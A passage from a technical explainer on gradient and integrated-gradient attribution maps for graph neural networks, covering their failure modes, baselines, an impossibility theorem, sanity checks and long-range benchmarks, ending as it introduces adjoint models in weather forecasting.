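At $x_7=0$ the derivative with respect to $x_7$ is 10, so $x_7$ has 91% of the influence and the mean distance is 5.5 hops. But no change in $x_7$ moves $y$ by more than 0.01.

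The example is artificial, but *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists rapidly varying gradients in deep networks among the known causes of misleading maps. It recommends SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. This works on the ripple because its derivative, $10\cos(1000\,x_7)$, is positive as often as it is negative.

However, the averaging has to keep the signs, and the range measures described earlier take absolute values before averaging. The average of $|10\cos(1000\,x_7)|$ over many inputs is 6.4, so $x_7$ would still have 86% of the average influence.

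In other cases, averaging the signed derivatives can hide a real dependence. Let $y = x_2x_7$, where $x_2$ is +1 in half the examples and −1 in the other half. The derivative with respect to $x_7$ equals $x_2$, so it averages to zero, although flipping the sign of $x_7$ always flips the sign of $y$. Averaging the absolute values gives 1, which correctly reflects the dependence. A researcher who has only the averages cannot tell which of the two situations applies.

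### Units and categories

A gradient is the change in output per unit of input, so it depends on the unit. Suppose the output rises by 1 for each degree of temperature at node 2 and by 0.002 for each metre of height at node 7. Node 7 then has 0.2% of the influence, and the mean distance is 1.01 hops. If the dataset gives heights in kilometres instead, the derivative with respect to height becomes 2. Node 7 then has 67% of the influence, and the mean distance is 4.3 hops, even though the predictions are identical.

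Dividing each feature by its standard deviation removes the dependence on units, but the result then depends on which data the standard deviation comes from. Height, for example, varies by thousands of metres from place to place but not over time at any one place.

Categories such as atom types cannot change by a tiny amount. Networks usually encode a type as a list of zeros with a single 1. With only two types, carbon is $(c,n) = (1,0)$ and nitrogen is $(0,1)$. Suppose the atom at node 7 is carbon and the output includes the term $n^2$. The term's derivatives with respect to $c$ and $n$ are both zero, but replacing the carbon with nitrogen raises it from 0 to 1. The term $cn$ has the reverse problem. Its derivative with respect to $n$ is 1, but the term is zero for every atom, since no atom is both carbon and nitrogen.

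Bianchi's method of swapping one permitted value for another avoids both errors. But Baldassarre and Azizpour caution that replacing one atom or bond can produce a fundamentally different molecule, or an impossible one. They also think one shade per node is too coarse when node features include both numbers and categories, and recommend showing the importance of each feature separately.

### Distant information in a nearby input

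A gradient map assigns influence to the node that holds an input, even if that input was computed from data at other nodes. Suppose that, before the network runs, a script gives each node on the path an extra feature $m$, the average of $x_1$ to $x_7$. If the output at node 1 is its own $m_1$, the map puts 100% of the influence at node 1. But raising $x_7$ by 1 in the original data and rerunning the script and the network raises the output by 1/7.

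If the preprocessing is differentiable, one can extend the chain rule through it:

$$\frac{dy}{dx_7} = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_7} + \sum_i \frac{\partial y}{\partial m_i}\,\frac{dm_i}{dx_7}$$

The first term is the ordinary map, which is 0 here. The second is the missing 1/7.

Positional encodings, the position features of graph transformers, cause the same problem. A common choice is the node's entry in an eigenvector of the graph Laplacian, a matrix that records which nodes are linked. Each entry depends on the entire graph. On the seven-node path, node 1's entry in the first non-constant eigenvector is 0.521, up to an arbitrary sign. Adding an eighth node at the far end changes it to 0.490. A network that uses only node 1's own features can therefore respond to a change seven hops away, even though its gradient map would look entirely local.

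If the inputs include coordinates and all training examples come from one city map, a network can learn which surroundings go with each location and store this knowledge in its weights. Liang and colleagues limited routes to 16 hops to prevent this kind of shortcut. Changing the distant nodes would not affect such a network's output, so a gradient or attention map that highlights only nearby nodes describes the network correctly. The right answer may still depend on distant places, however, and the network would probably fail in a city it had not seen.

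When two inputs are correlated, the influence can end up at either. In the earlier copying task, the answer was $x_7$, and $x_2$ nearly always had the same value. If the two always match in training, then

$$y = w\,x_2 + (1-w)\,x_7$$

is exactly right for any $w$. The mean distance is 1 hop for $w=1$ and 6 hops for $w=0$. For $w=3$ the network computes $3x_2 - 2x_7$, with a mean distance of 3 hops. Each map is correct for its own network. The data do not favour one of these networks over another, so the choice depends on details of training such as the random starting weights.

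One way to handle correlated inputs is to score them as a group. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual features cannot represent certain very simple functions, even with only one group of correlated features, whereas scores for groups can. In the example, $x_2$ and $x_7$ have a combined weight of 1 for any $w$. But one is one hop away and the other is six, so the group's score cannot be assigned to a single distance in a distance profile.

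### Dependence on the edges

The output also depends on which nodes are linked, and derivatives with respect to node features can miss this dependence entirely. Suppose that in the first layer, each node sends the message 1 to its neighbours regardless of its features, and adds up the messages it receives to get its number of edges. In the second layer, each node adds up its neighbours' counts. On the seven-node path, node 1's only neighbour is node 2, which has two edges, so the output at node 1 is 2. Deleting the edge between nodes 2 and 3 lowers this output to 1, but the derivative with respect to every node feature is zero, so the map is blank.

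Baldassarre and Azizpour point out that when a graph's edges have no features, or all have the same ones, no gradient reaches the connections, even though the presence of a connection is information. They propose combining maps from several message-passing steps, so that important connections show up in the intermediate states. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, attribution methods for graphs must account for both the edges and the node features.

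Another approach is to multiply each message by a number $z$ that is normally 1 and differentiate with respect to $z$. In the counting example, the derivative for the first-layer message from node 3 to node 2 is 1, which matches the effect of deleting that message. But no derivative on the present graph would reveal the information that a new edge, such as one between nodes 1 and 7, could bring in.

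### Local steps that add up to a global calculation

Many layers that each use only direct neighbours can together solve a problem that involves the whole graph. Finding the shortest route from a source is an example. Every node $v$ stores its best known distance $D_v$ from the source, which starts at 0 for the source itself and at a very large number elsewhere. In each layer, it makes the update

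$$D_v \leftarrow \min\Big(D_v,\ \min_{u \in N(v)} \big(D_u + \ell_{uv}\big)\Big)$$

where $\ell_{uv}$ is the length of the edge from $u$ to $v$. After as many layers as the longest shortest route has edges, every node has the correct distance. A map of any one layer would show a reach of one hop, although the finished calculation compares routes across the entire graph.

A gradient map of the full calculation reaches further but shows only the shortest route, omitting those the algorithm had to rule out. Suppose one route to a node has three edges of length 2 and another has edges of length 3 and 4. The shortest distance is 6, with a derivative of 1 for each edge on the first route and 0 for each edge on the second. Yet reducing the edge of length 4 to 1 lowers the shortest distance to 4. Lengthening an edge on the first route by 5 raises the shortest distance by only 1, because the second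 route then becomes the shortest.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan proposed integrated gradients as a remedy for the failures of the plain gradient. They begin with two properties that any attribution method should have:

- **Sensitivity.** If an input and a baseline differ in one feature and lead to different outputs, that feature must get a non-zero score.
- **Implementation invariance.** Two networks that compute the same function must get the same scores, however they are built.

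The plain gradient lacks the first property, as the saturation example shows. Integrated gradients has both. Instead of taking the gradient only at the input $x$, it moves in a straight line from a baseline $x'$ to $x$ and averages the gradient along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j(x) = (x_j - x'_j)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\,d\alpha$$

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(x')$, a property that researchers call completeness.

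In the saturation example, let the baseline be $x_2 = x_7 = 0$. Along the straight line from the baseline to the input, the derivative with respect to $x_7$ is 1 for the first half and 0 for the second half. Its average is ½, and multiplying by the change of 2 in $x_7$ gives $x_7$ a score of 1. The derivative with respect to $x_2$ is always 1, and $x_2$ changes by 1, so it also scores 1. The two scores add up to 2, the difference between $y=2$ at the input and $y=0$ at the baseline.

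Integrated gradients also handles the ripple correctly, because completeness requires the attribution to $x_7$ to equal the change in output that $x_7$ causes. Switching from metres to kilometres does not affect the attribution, because the derivative becomes a thousand times larger while the difference $x_j - x'_j$ becomes a thousand times smaller.

In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over a limited number of points, which can be very inaccurate when the gradient changes quickly. For the ripple at $x_7=0.5$, the correct score from a zero baseline is −0.005, but averaging the gradient at 20 evenly spaced points gives 0.64. The error is easy to detect because the scores no longer add up to the change in output, as completeness requires.

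### How the baseline changes the answer

The result for the saturation example depends on the baseline. In the table, the baseline of $x_2$ is always 0 and the baseline of $x_7$ varies. The last column shows the mean distance of the scores.

| Baseline of $x_7$ | Score of $x_7$ | Share of $x_7$ | Mean distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 67% | 4.3 hops |
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 3.5 hops |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 33% | 2.7 hops |
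| 1 or more | 0 | 0% | 1.0 hop |

All of these rows are correct, but the output is compared with a different baseline in each, so a claim about range based on integrated gradients is incomplete without the baseline.

Whether a baseline of zero is neutral depends on what zero means in the data. For temperature, it could be the freezing point of water, absolute zero or, if the data are standardised, the average of the training set. For an atom type encoded as a list, all zeros does not represent any atom. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) lists baselines that researchers have used for images, including blurred images, random pixels and the image most different from the input. Each has drawbacks, and one can average over many baselines instead. Averaging still requires choosing a range of baselines. In the saturation example, baselines spread evenly between 0 and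 2 give $x_7$ an average score of 0.25.

Saturated parts of the line, where the output barely changes, can also distort the scores. The inputs' contributions there sum to nearly zero, but individual contributions can be large and cancel out. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) found that these parts substantially affected the scores in image classifiers, and that leaving them out made the scores less noisy and more faithful to the model.

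A score also doesn't measure how much the output would change if one input changed alone. For $y = x_2x_7$ with both inputs at 1 and a baseline of zero, each input gets a score of ½, but setting either one to zero lowers $y$ by 1.

On graphs, this sharing of credit lowers the scores of edges on long routes. *Interpreting Graph Neural Networks for NLP With Differentiable Edge Masking* (2020) applies integrated gradients to edges by raising the multipliers of all messages from 0 to 1 together, and reports that this systematically underestimates information that crosses many edges. Suppose a node receives one signal of size 1 across a single edge and another across a separate route of six edges. When all the multipliers equal $\alpha$, the output is $\alpha + \alpha^6$. The single edge scores 1 and each edge of the long route scores 1/6, yet deleting any of the seven would lower the output by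 exactly 1. Turning edges off also changes how many edges each node has, so the network may be running on graphs unlike any in its training data.

### A gene network

In *Hypothesis Generation and Semantic Attribution in Inverse Perturbation Modeling*, Passigan and Kellis (2026) used integrated gradients to measure how much of a prediction came from beyond a node's direct neighbours. The 17,308 nodes of their graph represent genes, and the edges represent known relationships between them from biological databases. The training data pair the activity of thousands of genes in untreated cancer cells with their activity after one gene is knocked out (disabled), and the network has to identify that gene.

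After training, Passigan and Kellis replaced the "after" measurement with a pattern they wanted and used the network's ranking to suggest which gene to knock out. In their main example, on a line of lung-cancer cells, they requested changes in 157 genes whose activity is associated with patient survival. The network ranked the gene TTK highly, although they had not requested a change in TTK's own activity. Integrated gradients, with no requested change as the baseline, divides the resulting rise in TTK's score among the 157 changes.

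The gene TTK has 92 direct neighbours. Genes outside this group accounted for 30.2% of the total absolute attribution in one trained network and 26.3% in another. For CKS2, which has 34 direct neighbours, the share from genes outside that group was 58.6% in a melanoma cell line. The network therefore uses information from more than one hop away, but Passigan and Kellis caution that the percentages establish "multi-hop input dependence, not a particular attributed route".

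The percentages also depend on the request. A gene that the request leaves unchanged has the same value at the baseline and at the input, so its attribution is zero. The share from outside the neighbourhood therefore depends partly on which of the requested genes are neighbours. When Passigan and Kellis reduced the requested changes to about a quarter of their original size, the share for TTK fell from 30.2% to 28.0% in the first network and from 26.3% to 17.3% in the second.

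Identifying the disabled gene does not seem to have required using distant genes. On cell lines absent from training, one-layer networks, which use only direct neighbours, did about as well as four-layer ones. They scored 0.1463 and 0.1456 respectively, on a scale where 1 means always ranking the right gene first. Four layers helped somewhat on new measurements of cell lines seen in training, raising the score from 0.1213 to 0.1352.

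The study also has a real example in which attribution appears at a node that was not the source of the information. The request did not change the gene MAD1L1, so its input attribution was zero. Passigan and Kellis then applied the same accounting to the network's internal states, using a related method called conductance. Just before the last layer, MAD1L1's state contained information received from other genes, and it contributed 0.432 to a total rise of 1.517 in the first network and 0.245 of 1.329 in the second. MAD1L1 would therefore be one of the brightest nodes in a map of that layer's states, even though it would be dark in a map of the inputs.

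The sign can differ too. In the melanoma example, the requested decrease in the gene SKP2 counted against CKS2, but the final message from SKP2 to CKS2 was the strongest one in favour of CKS2. That message carried information from many genes, not just the change to SKP2.

To check the attributions, Passigan and Kellis deleted individual messages and measured how much the network's response to the request fell. Across 333 suggested genes in nine cell lines, the average correlation between a message's conductance and the effect of deleting it was 0.86 in the first layer but only 0.43 in the last. For TTK, the last layer's correlation was negative in both networks. The attributions satisfied completeness in every case, so completeness does not guarantee that a message's score predicts the effect of deleting it.

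### An impossibility theorem

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general limit on attribution methods that are both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. These methods include integrated gradients and SHAP, a popular method based on combinations of features.

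Suppose a user wants to know how a model responds when feature $j$ changes by up to $\delta$ around its present value. The user has two hypotheses, such as "the output rises" and "the output stays the same", and must choose between them using only the attribution. Specificity is the probability of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the probability of correctly rejecting it, each for the least favourable model. The theorem states that

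$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who ignores the attribution and flips a coin achieves equality, so the attribution offers no guaranteed improvement over guessing.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the feature must be able to vary continuously around its current value, and the baseline must include values outside the range the user is asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues expect similar results for discrete features that can take more than a few values. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that range with different piecewise-linear behaviour outside it. ReLU networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

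An example with one feature shows why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the input 2, and consider three piecewise linear functions that are all 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Each bends only at the halfway point, where their values are 1, −4 and 6. If each continues in a straight line past the input, their slopes there are 0, 5 and −5, yet completeness gives all three a score of 1. A positive score therefore does not mean that increasing the feature increases the output, and a score of zero does not mean that the output does not depend on it.

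This does not overturn the gene study's main finding. If integrated gradients gives an input a non-zero score, the output's derivative with respect to that input must be non-zero somewhere between the baseline and the input, so the network depends on it. But the theorem shows that, without further assumptions, we cannot use the score's size or sign to predict how the output responds to modest changes around the input.

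The theorem is about worst-case models, and attributions could be more reliable on the models people actually train. For a simple family of curves with random coefficients, Bilodeau and colleagues prove that the sign of the score disagrees with the slope at the input between 25% and 50% of the time. They also trained ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets, and tested whether attributions can be used to identify which direction of change raises the output and which features the output responds to strongly. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every test. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a simple linear model around the input, were sometimes much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on the images. None of the models was a graph network, so it is still unknown how often the problem arises in graph networks.

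All of these methods still recover a linear model's behaviour exactly. For small enough changes, the plain gradient also reliably distinguishes features that matter from those that do not, but integrated gradients may fail to do so even then. As the ripple shows, "small enough" can mean very small.

For larger changes, researchers can run the model repeatedly on altered inputs. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this works if there is a known limit on how steeply the output can change. For ten features, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect more than 90% of cases where changing the features by 5% changes the output by over 1%, with no false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features. In a model as large as GraphCast, researchers could not test every combination, so they have to decide in advance which changes to try.

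## Testing a map by changing the inputs

Researchers can test a map directly by running the trained network on an altered graph. If a map of the seven-node path puts most of the influence on node 7, but the output stays the same for every valid value of $x_7$, the map overstates that node's importance, unless another input carries the same information. If the map gives node 7 little or no influence but the output changes with $x_7$, the map fails to show a dependence.

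Removing every node beyond three hops tests the network's reliance on the whole distant region at once. Replacing the trained weights with random ones tests whether the map reflects anything the network learned. A researcher can also build a task whose answer lies at node 7, so any network that solves it must use that node.

### Replacing a distant label

Bianchi combined replacement with a task in which the answer is at a known distance. Each graph is a path with one node marked as the source and another as the query. The source carries one of five labels, which the network must reproduce at the query. Three distractor nodes carry unrelated labels. Bianchi trained the networks on 5,000 paths with the source 2 to 10 hops from the query, using five training runs per network, and then tested them at longer distances with 500 graphs per distance.

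Eight graph networks reached at least 99.6% accuracy on new graphs at the trained distances. A ninth, SONAR, never learned the task, so its failures at longer distances can't be attributed to distance. The table gives accuracy at longer distances, where guessing scores 20%.

| | Support | 11 hops | 12 hops | 15 hops | 20 hops | 21 hops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraphGPS | whole graph | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
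| GRIT | whole graph | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Stable-ChebNet | 20 hops | 100 | 100 | 99.7 | 95.4 | 20.0 |
| Tikhonov | whole graph | 100 | 100 | 97.7 | 30.1 | 24.4 |
| MP-SSM | 20 hops | 96.7 | 58.6 | 20.0 | 21.1 | 20.8 |
| A-DGN | 20 hops | 92.7 | 37.7 | 20.0 | 20.1 | 20.4 |
| GatedGCN | 20 hops | 54.6 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| AMP | 20 hops | 42.6 | 20.0 | 19.5 | 19.6 | 20.5 |

GraphGPS (called GPS in earlier sections) and GRIT, which use global attention, still had 100% accuracy at 40 hops. Stable-ChebNet, a Chebyshev network, failed exactly where its support ends, as one can predict from its architecture. The last four networks failed well inside their support, and Tikhonov, which solves a system of equations linking all the nodes, failed although its support has no limit. Training gave these networks no examples beyond 10 hops, so the experiment shows that they did not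 extend what they had learned, but does not establish whether they could learn to copy over 15 hops.

Accuracy alone does not reveal why a network fails. It might still respond to the source but turn the signal into the wrong label. Bianchi therefore kept the graph and the trained weights fixed, changed the source's label to each of the other four, and checked whether the prediction changed to match. At 15 hops, the predictions of GatedGCN and AMP never changed. A-DGN's changed in 0.01% of cases and MP-SSM's in 2.5%. Stable-ChebNet still followed the new label 95.5% of the time at 20 hops. (A network that always gives the same answer matches the new label 20% of the time by luck, so 20% is no sign of partial success.)

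When the distractors' labels were changed instead, 51% of MP-SSM's predictions at 15 hops changed, so the network was still responding to other nodes, but to the wrong nodes.

The longer distances also came with larger graphs, which might have caused the failures. To check, Bianchi moved the query to a node within 2 to 10 hops of the source and left the rest of the graph unchanged. All eight networks gave the right label again, so the distance to the source had caused the failures.

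### Small errors and long ranges

In the copying task, losing the distant input ruins the answer. When distant inputs each contribute a little, a network can lose them all and still look accurate. Bianchi tested this with paths on which every node's correct output combines the inputs of all nodes:

$$Y = (1-\alpha)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \alpha^k S^k X$$

This is the end result of the restart diffusion described earlier, with $\alpha$ in place of $\beta$. $X$ holds the inputs, $S$ mixes each node's neighbours, and $\alpha = 0.995$ makes influence extend far along the path.

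A Chebyshev filter with a support of 20 hops had a normalised squared error of 0.0275, on a scale where predicting zero everywhere scores 1. That looks like a success. But the filter's response to anything beyond 20 hops is exactly zero, and the correct response is not. To expose such losses, Bianchi compares the network's derivatives $\hat K_{vu}$ with the correct ones $K_{vu}$ for distant nodes only:

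$$E_{\text{tail}} = \frac{\sum_{u:\,d(u,v)>20} \lVert \hat K_{vu} - K_{vu}\rVert^2}{\sum_{u:\,d(u,v)>20} \lVert K_{vu}\rVert^2}$$

The filter's tail error is 1, the value that a complete loss of the tail would give. The average error stays low because the nodes beyond 20 hops account for only 1.6% to 1.9% of the squared response. As a control, Bianchi ran a model that solves the equations exactly. It is not a fair competitor, because it has the correct value of $\alpha$ built in, but its tail error of 0.00002 confirms that the measure is close to zero when the tail is correct.

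A network with a longer range can be less accurate. On a similar task with paths and ladder-shaped graphs, GraphGPS needed a radius of 48 hops to contain 90% of its influence, and 38.5% of the influence came from beyond 20 hops. Its error was 0.265, while Stable-ChebNet, which cannot use anything beyond 20 hops, had an error of 0.023. However, when Bianchi deepened GatedGCN from 5 layers to 20, its radius more than doubled and its error fell from 0.458 to 0.126.

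A fault in the calculation can even lengthen the range. The Tikhonov network solves its equations approximately, in repeated steps. With an exact solution, its radius was 20.1 hops and its error was 0.0001. When Bianchi stopped the solver after five steps, with the same trained weights, the radius rose to 38.8 hops and the error to 0.24.

Other faults barely change the range, so someone who monitored only the range would miss them. Bianchi reran the trained networks in BF16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits, and compared the results with 64-bit arithmetic. Stable-ChebNet's outputs shifted by 17.8% on average and its error rose by 0.077, to roughly four times its earlier value, while its radius stayed within 0.1% of the original. MP-SSM's outputs shifted by 7.2%, again with almost no change in radius.

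### Cutting molecules down to their surroundings

On real data, where the correct profile is usually unknown, a simple test is to delete every node beyond a given radius and see whether the prediction changes. But the deletion can also change the weights of the remaining edges. In a graph convolutional network without self-loops, the edge between nodes 3 and 4 of the seven-node path has weight $1/\sqrt{2\cdot 2} = 0.5$. Deleting nodes 5 to 7 leaves node 4 with one edge, which raises the weight to $1/\sqrt{2\cdot 1} \approx 0.71$. The output of a three-layer network at node 1 can therefore change, even though the features of nodes 5 to 7 cannot reach it.

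Bianchi's molecule test avoids this difficulty by comparing pairs of atoms. The networks learned from about 153,000 molecules to predict each atom's partial charge. Bianchi removed one input feature, each atom's distance from the molecule's centre of mass, because it carries information about the whole molecule.

The test then used pairs of atoms from different molecules whose surroundings matched exactly within 2, 3 or 4 bonds. The match covered the atoms, the bonds, the bond lengths in steps of 0.05 ångströms, and the bonds leading out of the matched region. Of 1,000 pairs chosen without looking at the charges, Bianchi kept the 240 in which the true charges clearly differed. The network had to identify the atom with the larger charge, first from the whole molecules and then from the matched surroundings alone.

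GRIT was right for 69% of the pairs with whole molecules (95% interval 65% to 73%) and 50% after cropping. The score after cropping is 50% by design, because the two crops in a pair are identical and get identical predictions, and a tie counts as half. This would be true even if a network responded oddly to molecules with missing pieces. The evidence that distant atoms help is therefore the score with whole molecules, which is above 50%.

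The table compares GRIT with four of the other networks. It lists each network's accuracy for whole molecules, as a percentage, grouped by the radius within which the surroundings match.

| | Average error in charge | 2 bonds | 3 bonds | 4 bonds | All pairs, radii weighted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRIT | 0.0059 | 76.7 | 65.2 | 64.8 | 69.0 |
| GatedGCN, 20 layers | 0.0060 | 74.4 | 58.9 | 53.9 | 62.4 |
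| GatedGCN, 3 layers | 0.0069 | 52.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.7 |
| SONAR | 0.0077 | 71.0 | 62.3 | 50.6 | 61.5 |
| Tikhonov | 0.0090 | 61.5 | 53.1 | 56.1 | 57.0 |

The three-layer GatedGCN cannot use anything beyond three bonds, so it scores exactly 50% at radii of 3 and 4. Yet its average error is lower than that of SONAR or Tikhonov, which both benefit from more distant atoms. Most atoms' charges presumably depend mainly on nearby atoms, so average error is a poor measure of how much a model uses distant ones.

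Only 55 of the pairs match out to four bonds, so the differences between networks at that radius are uncertain. The test shows that atoms more than two to four bonds away help, but not how much further the benefit extends. The useful atoms may lie just outside the matched region.

### Altered graphs that resemble nothing in training

The most common objection to all such tests is that a network may behave erratically on graphs unlike its training data. If the output changes after an alteration, the cause may be the missing information or the altered graph's difference from the training data.

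Using only valid replacements reduces the problem. In the copying task, this eliminates the problem because the labels are random and every combination of them could have occurred in training. On real data, a valid value can still be implausible next to its neighbours. For example, a temperature taken from another day may create a jump between adjacent grid points that never occurs in the atmosphere.

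Another remedy is to include altered graphs in the training data. In *Evaluating Attribution for Graph Neural Networks*, Sanchez-Lengeling, Wei and colleagues (2020) used a "null graph" as a neutral baseline for integrated gradients on molecules. A null graph has the same bonds as the real molecule but lists every atom and bond type as unspecified. To keep such graphs from being unlike anything in the training data, they added null versions of 20% of the positive examples and labelled them positive or negative at random. A network trained this way learns to favour neither class when given a null graph, as a neutral baseline requires. However, the map then describes a network trained with these extra examples, which may differ from the one a chemist would otherwise have used.

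### Randomising the weights

Changing the network instead of the graph avoids the objection about strange inputs. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues proposed two such tests for maps of image classifiers in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). In the first, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input. If the map hardly changes, it cannot be showing what the network learned. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. If the map looks the same for this network as for one trained on the true labels, it does not show anything about the relation between images and labels.

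The plain gradient changed substantially in both tests, and so did GradCAM, which works with the last convolutional layer instead of the input pixels. Guided backpropagation, which produces cleaner pictures by setting negative gradients to zero at every ReLU, failed. Its maps stayed almost the same however many layers Adebayo and colleagues randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained network.

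For integrated gradients, the result depended on how one compared the maps. The outline of a bird remained visible after many layers had random weights, because the method multiplies gradients by the input, which contains the bird's shape. But randomizing the weights scrambled the signs of the scores, and the rank correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) notes more generally that some similarity scores distinguished maps that looked alike.

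On graphs, even a correct gradient can fail the weight test. In a graph convolutional network without ReLU, the learned weights do not affect the normalised map, so replacing them with random weights leaves it unchanged. The failure would show that training had no effect on the distances, not that the gradient method is faulty. Adebayo and colleagues note that a map that does not depend on the weights may still carry information about the architecture.

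Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had biased the conclusion about guided backpropagation. A handwritten digit on a black background is the only object in the image, so a sensible map would highlight it for a trained network and might well do so for a random one. We therefore learn nothing about the method when the two networks' maps are similar.

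Yona and Greenfeld built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to each digit and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. In another, they placed two photographs side by side, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation now highlighted the relevant object, and its maps looked different from those of a random network. The plain gradient did equally well, so they concluded that the test may be too weak to distinguish between methods.

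Their evidence consists of example maps compared by eye, a kind of judgement Adebayo and colleagues warned against. They also accept that methods independent of the network should not be used. They do establish that a method's failure on one task does not show that it fails on every task. On the ordinary digits, guided backpropagation still gives nearly the same map with random weights, so it is of little use there for finding out what the network learned in training.

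Passing the test may also be weaker evidence than it seems. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the maps changed for every method that leaves the gradient calculation unmodified. One explanation it offers is that random weights make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. Part of the change would then be noise, which any gradient-based map would show. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* describes a variant that shuffles the trained weights within a layer, which at least keeps their sizes the same.

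### Comparing maps with planted evidence

A map can depend on the trained weights and still highlight the wrong nodes. Checking for this requires knowing which nodes are the right ones. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues used molecules labeled by simple rules, such as "contains a benzene ring" or "contains both a fluoride and a carbonyl group". A good map should highlight the atoms of the groups named in the rule. For the rules with two groups, they included equal numbers of molecules with both groups, with neither, and with each one alone, so a network could not use one group as a sign of the other.

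They trained networks in 195 configurations for each combination of architecture and task, and kept the best tenth, all of which were right more than 95% of the time. They scored each map by how well its ranking separated the planted atoms from the rest, as in the pyridine test. Integrated gradients and class activation mapping did best across tasks and architectures. Class activation mapping multiplies each node's state after the last layer by the weights the network uses to turn those states into a prediction. Networks with random weights produced maps no better than chance.

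The comparison assumes that an accurate network uses all of the planted atoms and nothing else, which may not be true. If two neighbouring aromatic atoms are enough to recognise a benzene ring, a network might respond to those two and ignore the other four. A map that highlights only those two would then describe the network correctly but score lower than a less accurate map that highlights the whole ring.

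Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues acknowledge that, in a solubility task, a network might predict the right values without following the chemical rule behind them, but they think the networks' accuracy makes this unlikely. That is reasonable if only one rule fits the data, but a network following a different rule that gives the same answers would be just as accurate. The researchers also report that the maps' scores declined late in training, even when the networks predicted new molecules as well as before. Either the maps became worse or the networks came to rely on different atoms. Comparing the maps with the planted atoms cannot show which, but deleting or replacing the atoms in question would help.

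### A benchmark that rules out shortcuts

A better-designed task can force the network to use the planted evidence. In *GLoRa*, Zhou, Kharlamov and Kostylev (2025) argue that earlier artificial tests of long-range ability do not do this. In one of them, the last node of a chain must report a number stored at the first node. A network can solve it by checking whether any node without incoming edges holds a 1, however far away that node is.

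For a chosen length $d$, GLoRa labels the target node True if a path of at most $d$ edges leads to it from a source node without passing through a "hole". Every node holds two numbers. The first is 1 for a source node, and the second is 1 for ordinary nodes and 0 for holes.

With a single chain, the network could again take a shortcut by looking for a hole anywhere in the graph, so the generator adds 5 to 10 alternative chains, each with a hole. Both positive and negative examples then contain holes. The generator also adds a few more holes at random, so that counting them does not help, and varies the length of the main chain between two thirds of $d$ and $d$. To answer correctly, a network has to check whether some path has no holes from end to end.

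Zhou and colleagues prove that, with enough examples, the probability that every function fitting all of them relies on a path of length $d$ can be made as close to 1 as desired. Relying on a path means, among other things, that changing any one of its intermediate nodes can change the answer. On such a positive example, a map that leaves part of the hole-free path dark has missed something the network needs. The theorem shows that some number of examples is enough, but it doesn't show that the 8,000 training examples per length in the experiments are.

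The tests covered about 35 systems at path lengths $d$ from 3 to 15, always with two more layers than the path required. Most systems became much less accurate before $d$ reached 9, and none was reliable much beyond 11. The best were GatedGCN and two of its variants. Graph transformers did badly even on very short paths.

This seems to contradict Bianchi's result because the two tasks require different things. In Bianchi's task, GatedGCN failed soon after 10 hops, while two networks with global attention copied labels perfectly over 40 hops. To copy a label, a network with global attention can attend directly to the node marked as the source and ignore everything in between, so the distance hardly matters. In GLoRa, the nodes in between decide the answer, and a network must identify which of them form a connected path. Success at retrieving one distant input is therefore poor evidence that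 a network can follow a long chain of them.

Zhou and colleagues also conclude that over-smoothing, vanishing gradients and over-squashing do not explain the failures. The final states of the target nodes still differed from one another at $d=13$, and the training gradients in the first layer stayed well above zero. They argue against over-squashing because the number of paths to the target stays below a small limit that does not grow with $d$. This argument rules out a computational bottleneck, but it does not rule out a loss of sensitivity to distant nodes, because they did not measure how strongly the output responds to each node on the path.

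## Gradient maps of weather models and other mesh networks

Meteorologists were already mapping the gradients of physics-based weather forecasts in the 1990s. They wanted to know where a small error in the starting data would worsen a forecast most, for example to decide where a research aircraft should take extra measurements. Weather is therefore one of the few fields where researchers can compare a neural network's gradient map with one from a model built on known physics.

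### Adjoint models

A forecast model advances the state of the atmosphere, $x$, in steps. If $M_k$ is the Jacobian of step $k$, a small change $\delta x_0$ in the starting state turns after $n$ steps into

$$\delta x_n = M_n \cdots M_2 M_1\, \delta x_0$$

Finding the derivative of one result with respect to every input this way would take a separate run for each input. The adjoint model transposes the matrices and applies them in the opposite order. For a score $s$, such as the forecast rainfall in one town,

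$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_0} = M_1^\top M_2^\top \cdots M_n^\top \frac{\partial s}{\partial x_n}$$

so a single backward run gives all the derivatives. Backpropagation from a score to the inputs does the same calculation, as Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) point out in *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*.

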